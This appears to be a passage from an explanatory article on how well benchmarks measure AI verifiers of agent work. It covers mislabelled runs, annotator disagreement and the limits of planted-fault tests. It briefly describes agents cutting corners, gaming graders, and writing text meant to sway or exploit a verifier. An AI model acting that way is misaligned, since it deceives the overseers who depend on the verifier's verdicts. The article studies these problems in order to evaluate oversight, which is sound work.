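All these calculations assume that the test's verdicts are right. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successes in AgentRewardBench, a public benchmark. The expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the task asked for an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. The expert applied the researchers' own guidelines, so some of the eight may be differences of opinion. Gurram's validator also exposed mistakes by careful annotators.

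Wrong labels distort a verifier's measured catch rate most when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, and annotators mislabel 2% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones. They would mark 98 faulty runs and 198 sound runs as faulty. A perfect verifier would flag only 98 of those 296 runs, so its measured catch rate would be 33%.

Even good labels limit what a test can show. Sanayei and colleagues' annotators disagreed with each other on 5% of requirements before a senior annotator decided, while Sauron's verdicts differed from the final labels on 2.5%. The researchers reviewed all 65 of those differences and found that 62 concerned how to read the requirement and three concerned the evidence. In one typical case, the requirement gave a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent wrote "May 22". The annotators accepted this, but Sauron rejected it. A higher score on this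 test would mostly mean closer agreement with the annotators about such details.

### Other faults, and the finished work

The paired test gives all 13 kinds of fault equal weight, but they won't be equally common in a real pipeline. If most of a pipeline's faults were misplaced calls, Sauron would do much worse than its average in the test. Some planted faults are also unusually easy to recognise, such as a sentence in which the agent admits to cutting corners because it thinks it is being graded. An agent under pressure to pass would have no reason to write that. Sanayei and colleagues caution that text written to sway the verifier can mislead it, and that their test doesn't show how well Sauron would do against an agent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

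A better score for a checker also does not prove that the finished work will improve. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether agents trained with a more accurate verifier become better, and Sanayei and colleagues leave the same question to future work. The two error rates could affect training differently, because accepting bad work rewards an agent for producing it, while rejecting good work may only slow the agent's learning.

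The same gap exists for verifiers that work alongside an agent, since Agent-as-a-Verifier's gains came with much longer runs. A direct test would run one agent on the same tasks and time limit with each of two verifiers of different measured quality, then count how many finished results are correct.
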